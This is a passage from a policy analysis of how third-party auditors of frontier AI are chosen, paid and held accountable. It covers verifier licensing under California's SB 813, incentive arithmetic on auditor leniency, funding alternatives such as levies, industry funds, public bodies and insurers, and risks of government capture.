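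Proponents mainly answer that a lenient verifier could lose its licence. They also see advantages in keeping the technical work outside government. Jerry McNerney, the state senator behind SB 813, wanted standards from outside experts "who can nimbly adapt to evolving technology", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that independent verifiers could keep factual findings separate from political decisions. Scholl replies that the fact that vaccines are safe has not protected them from politics.

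The threat of losing its licence deters a verifier from leniency only if leniency makes that loss likely enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leniency earns a verifier an extra 1 million a year and that its licence is worth 20 million. If leniency adds 2 percentage points to its yearly chance of losing the licence, its expected loss is only 0.4 million a year, so it still profits. Leniency would lose it money only if the added chance were above 5 points. Credit-rating agencies faced too weak a threat, since Scholl thinks the penalties for their bad ratings were about a decade away and never large enough to threaten their survival.

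A regulator could raise the chance of detecting a verifier's poor work by re-testing a sample of the systems it had passed, much as engineering colleges re-measured pollution in Gujarat. SB 813 doesn't require re-testing. It has the state develop procedures for suspending or removing a verifier over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor work, but the state can use them only after someone discovers the problem.

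The state might also hesitate to take away an auditor's licence. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left. Even fewer organisations may be able to test the most advanced AI, so taking away one licence could delay every developer's next release.

### Other ways to choose and pay auditors

Under all these arrangements, the audited company can usually pick its auditor. Someone else could pick the auditor, pay it or do both, but each alternative creates a new form of dependence.

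| Who pays or selects | Dependence it reduces | Dependence it may create |
|---|---|---|
| A compulsory levy on AI companies | An auditor no longer loses income when one client leaves | On the body that collects and spends the levy |
| A voluntary industry fund | Companies no longer hire their own assessors | On the largest contributors, which can stop paying |
| A public body | Neither fees nor donations depend on the result | On politicians, and on companies for access if it has no legal powers |
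| A liability insurer | The insurer loses money if its assessor misses an insured fault | On the insurer, which has little reason to look for harm it doesn't cover |

From 2027, Illinois will charge large developers a small levy to cover their share of the state's cost of administering the Act. The state could raise the levy and use the money to assign and pay auditors, so that a developer couldn't punish a strict auditor by hiring another. Developers would then have more reason to lobby the agency about which auditors it assigns.

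Koivula and Tlaie's fund would begin without a law. They suggest that each leading company contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put this contribution at $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025, which they consider similar to what large US companies pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund. Assessors would rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference.

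One proposal is for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring together the founding members and provide the first money. That is probably the fastest way to start, but the companies could influence who qualifies as an assessor before any assessment takes place. A company that disliked the results could also leave. A law that made contributions compulsory would solve the problem of companies leaving, but not that of their influence over who qualifies.

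Taxpayers fund a public body such as UK AISI, so it can lose a company's goodwill without losing income. It still needs that goodwill to test unreleased models, because it has no legal right to access them. Its independence from the government is a separate question, because ministers may want AI companies to invest in the country and their departments may use the agents under test.

California shows how large a government's stake can be. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that AI-related companies in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a projected budget deficit into a surplus. The state still sued OpenAI, so a financial stake doesn't always lead to capture. But an elected attorney general who files a public lawsuit is in a different position from a civil servant who tests models in private.

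Secrecy makes this kind of capture harder to detect. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition later asked the White House to publish the framework for these reviews, arguing that the public has to be able to oversee them. Without the framework, outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had held back a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. Illinois's law does little about the government's own use of AI, since its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.

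A government can also leave the testing to others and keep the power to act on the results. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that qualified third parties test the most advanced models and that the government block or reverse the release of those that fail. He compared this to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration, which is also an example of what to avoid, because the agency relied on staff whom Boeing selected and paid. Anthropic's accompanying framework would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer and let them publish almost anything except confidential details. METR already works with Anthropic on similar terms, so Anthropic's competitors would probably have to change more than Anthropic would under such a rule.

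Insurers have a direct reason to want accurate audits, because they pay for the losses when an auditor misses a problem. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. An AI insurer could likewise choose the auditor and charge less to insure agents that pass.

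How much testing an insurer wants depends on the liability rules. In the worked example, the vendor bears 20 million of the harm if the fault causes an accident, so at a 5% chance the insurer expects to pay 1 million. It would not offer a discount large enough to cover tests that cost 2 million. If the vendor also had to compensate outsiders in full, the expected claim would rise to 2.5 million and the discount could pay for the tests. But if the policy paid no more than 20 million, the insurer's expected loss would return to 1 million, and a vendor with few assets would have little reason to pay the rest of the cost of the tests.

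AI also differs from boilers because one fault can affect many customers at once. If 1,000 manufacturers used the same invoice agent, an update could make it pay fake suppliers at all of them in the same week. An insurer might respond to this risk by limiting or refusing cover, and it would then have no reason to send an auditor.
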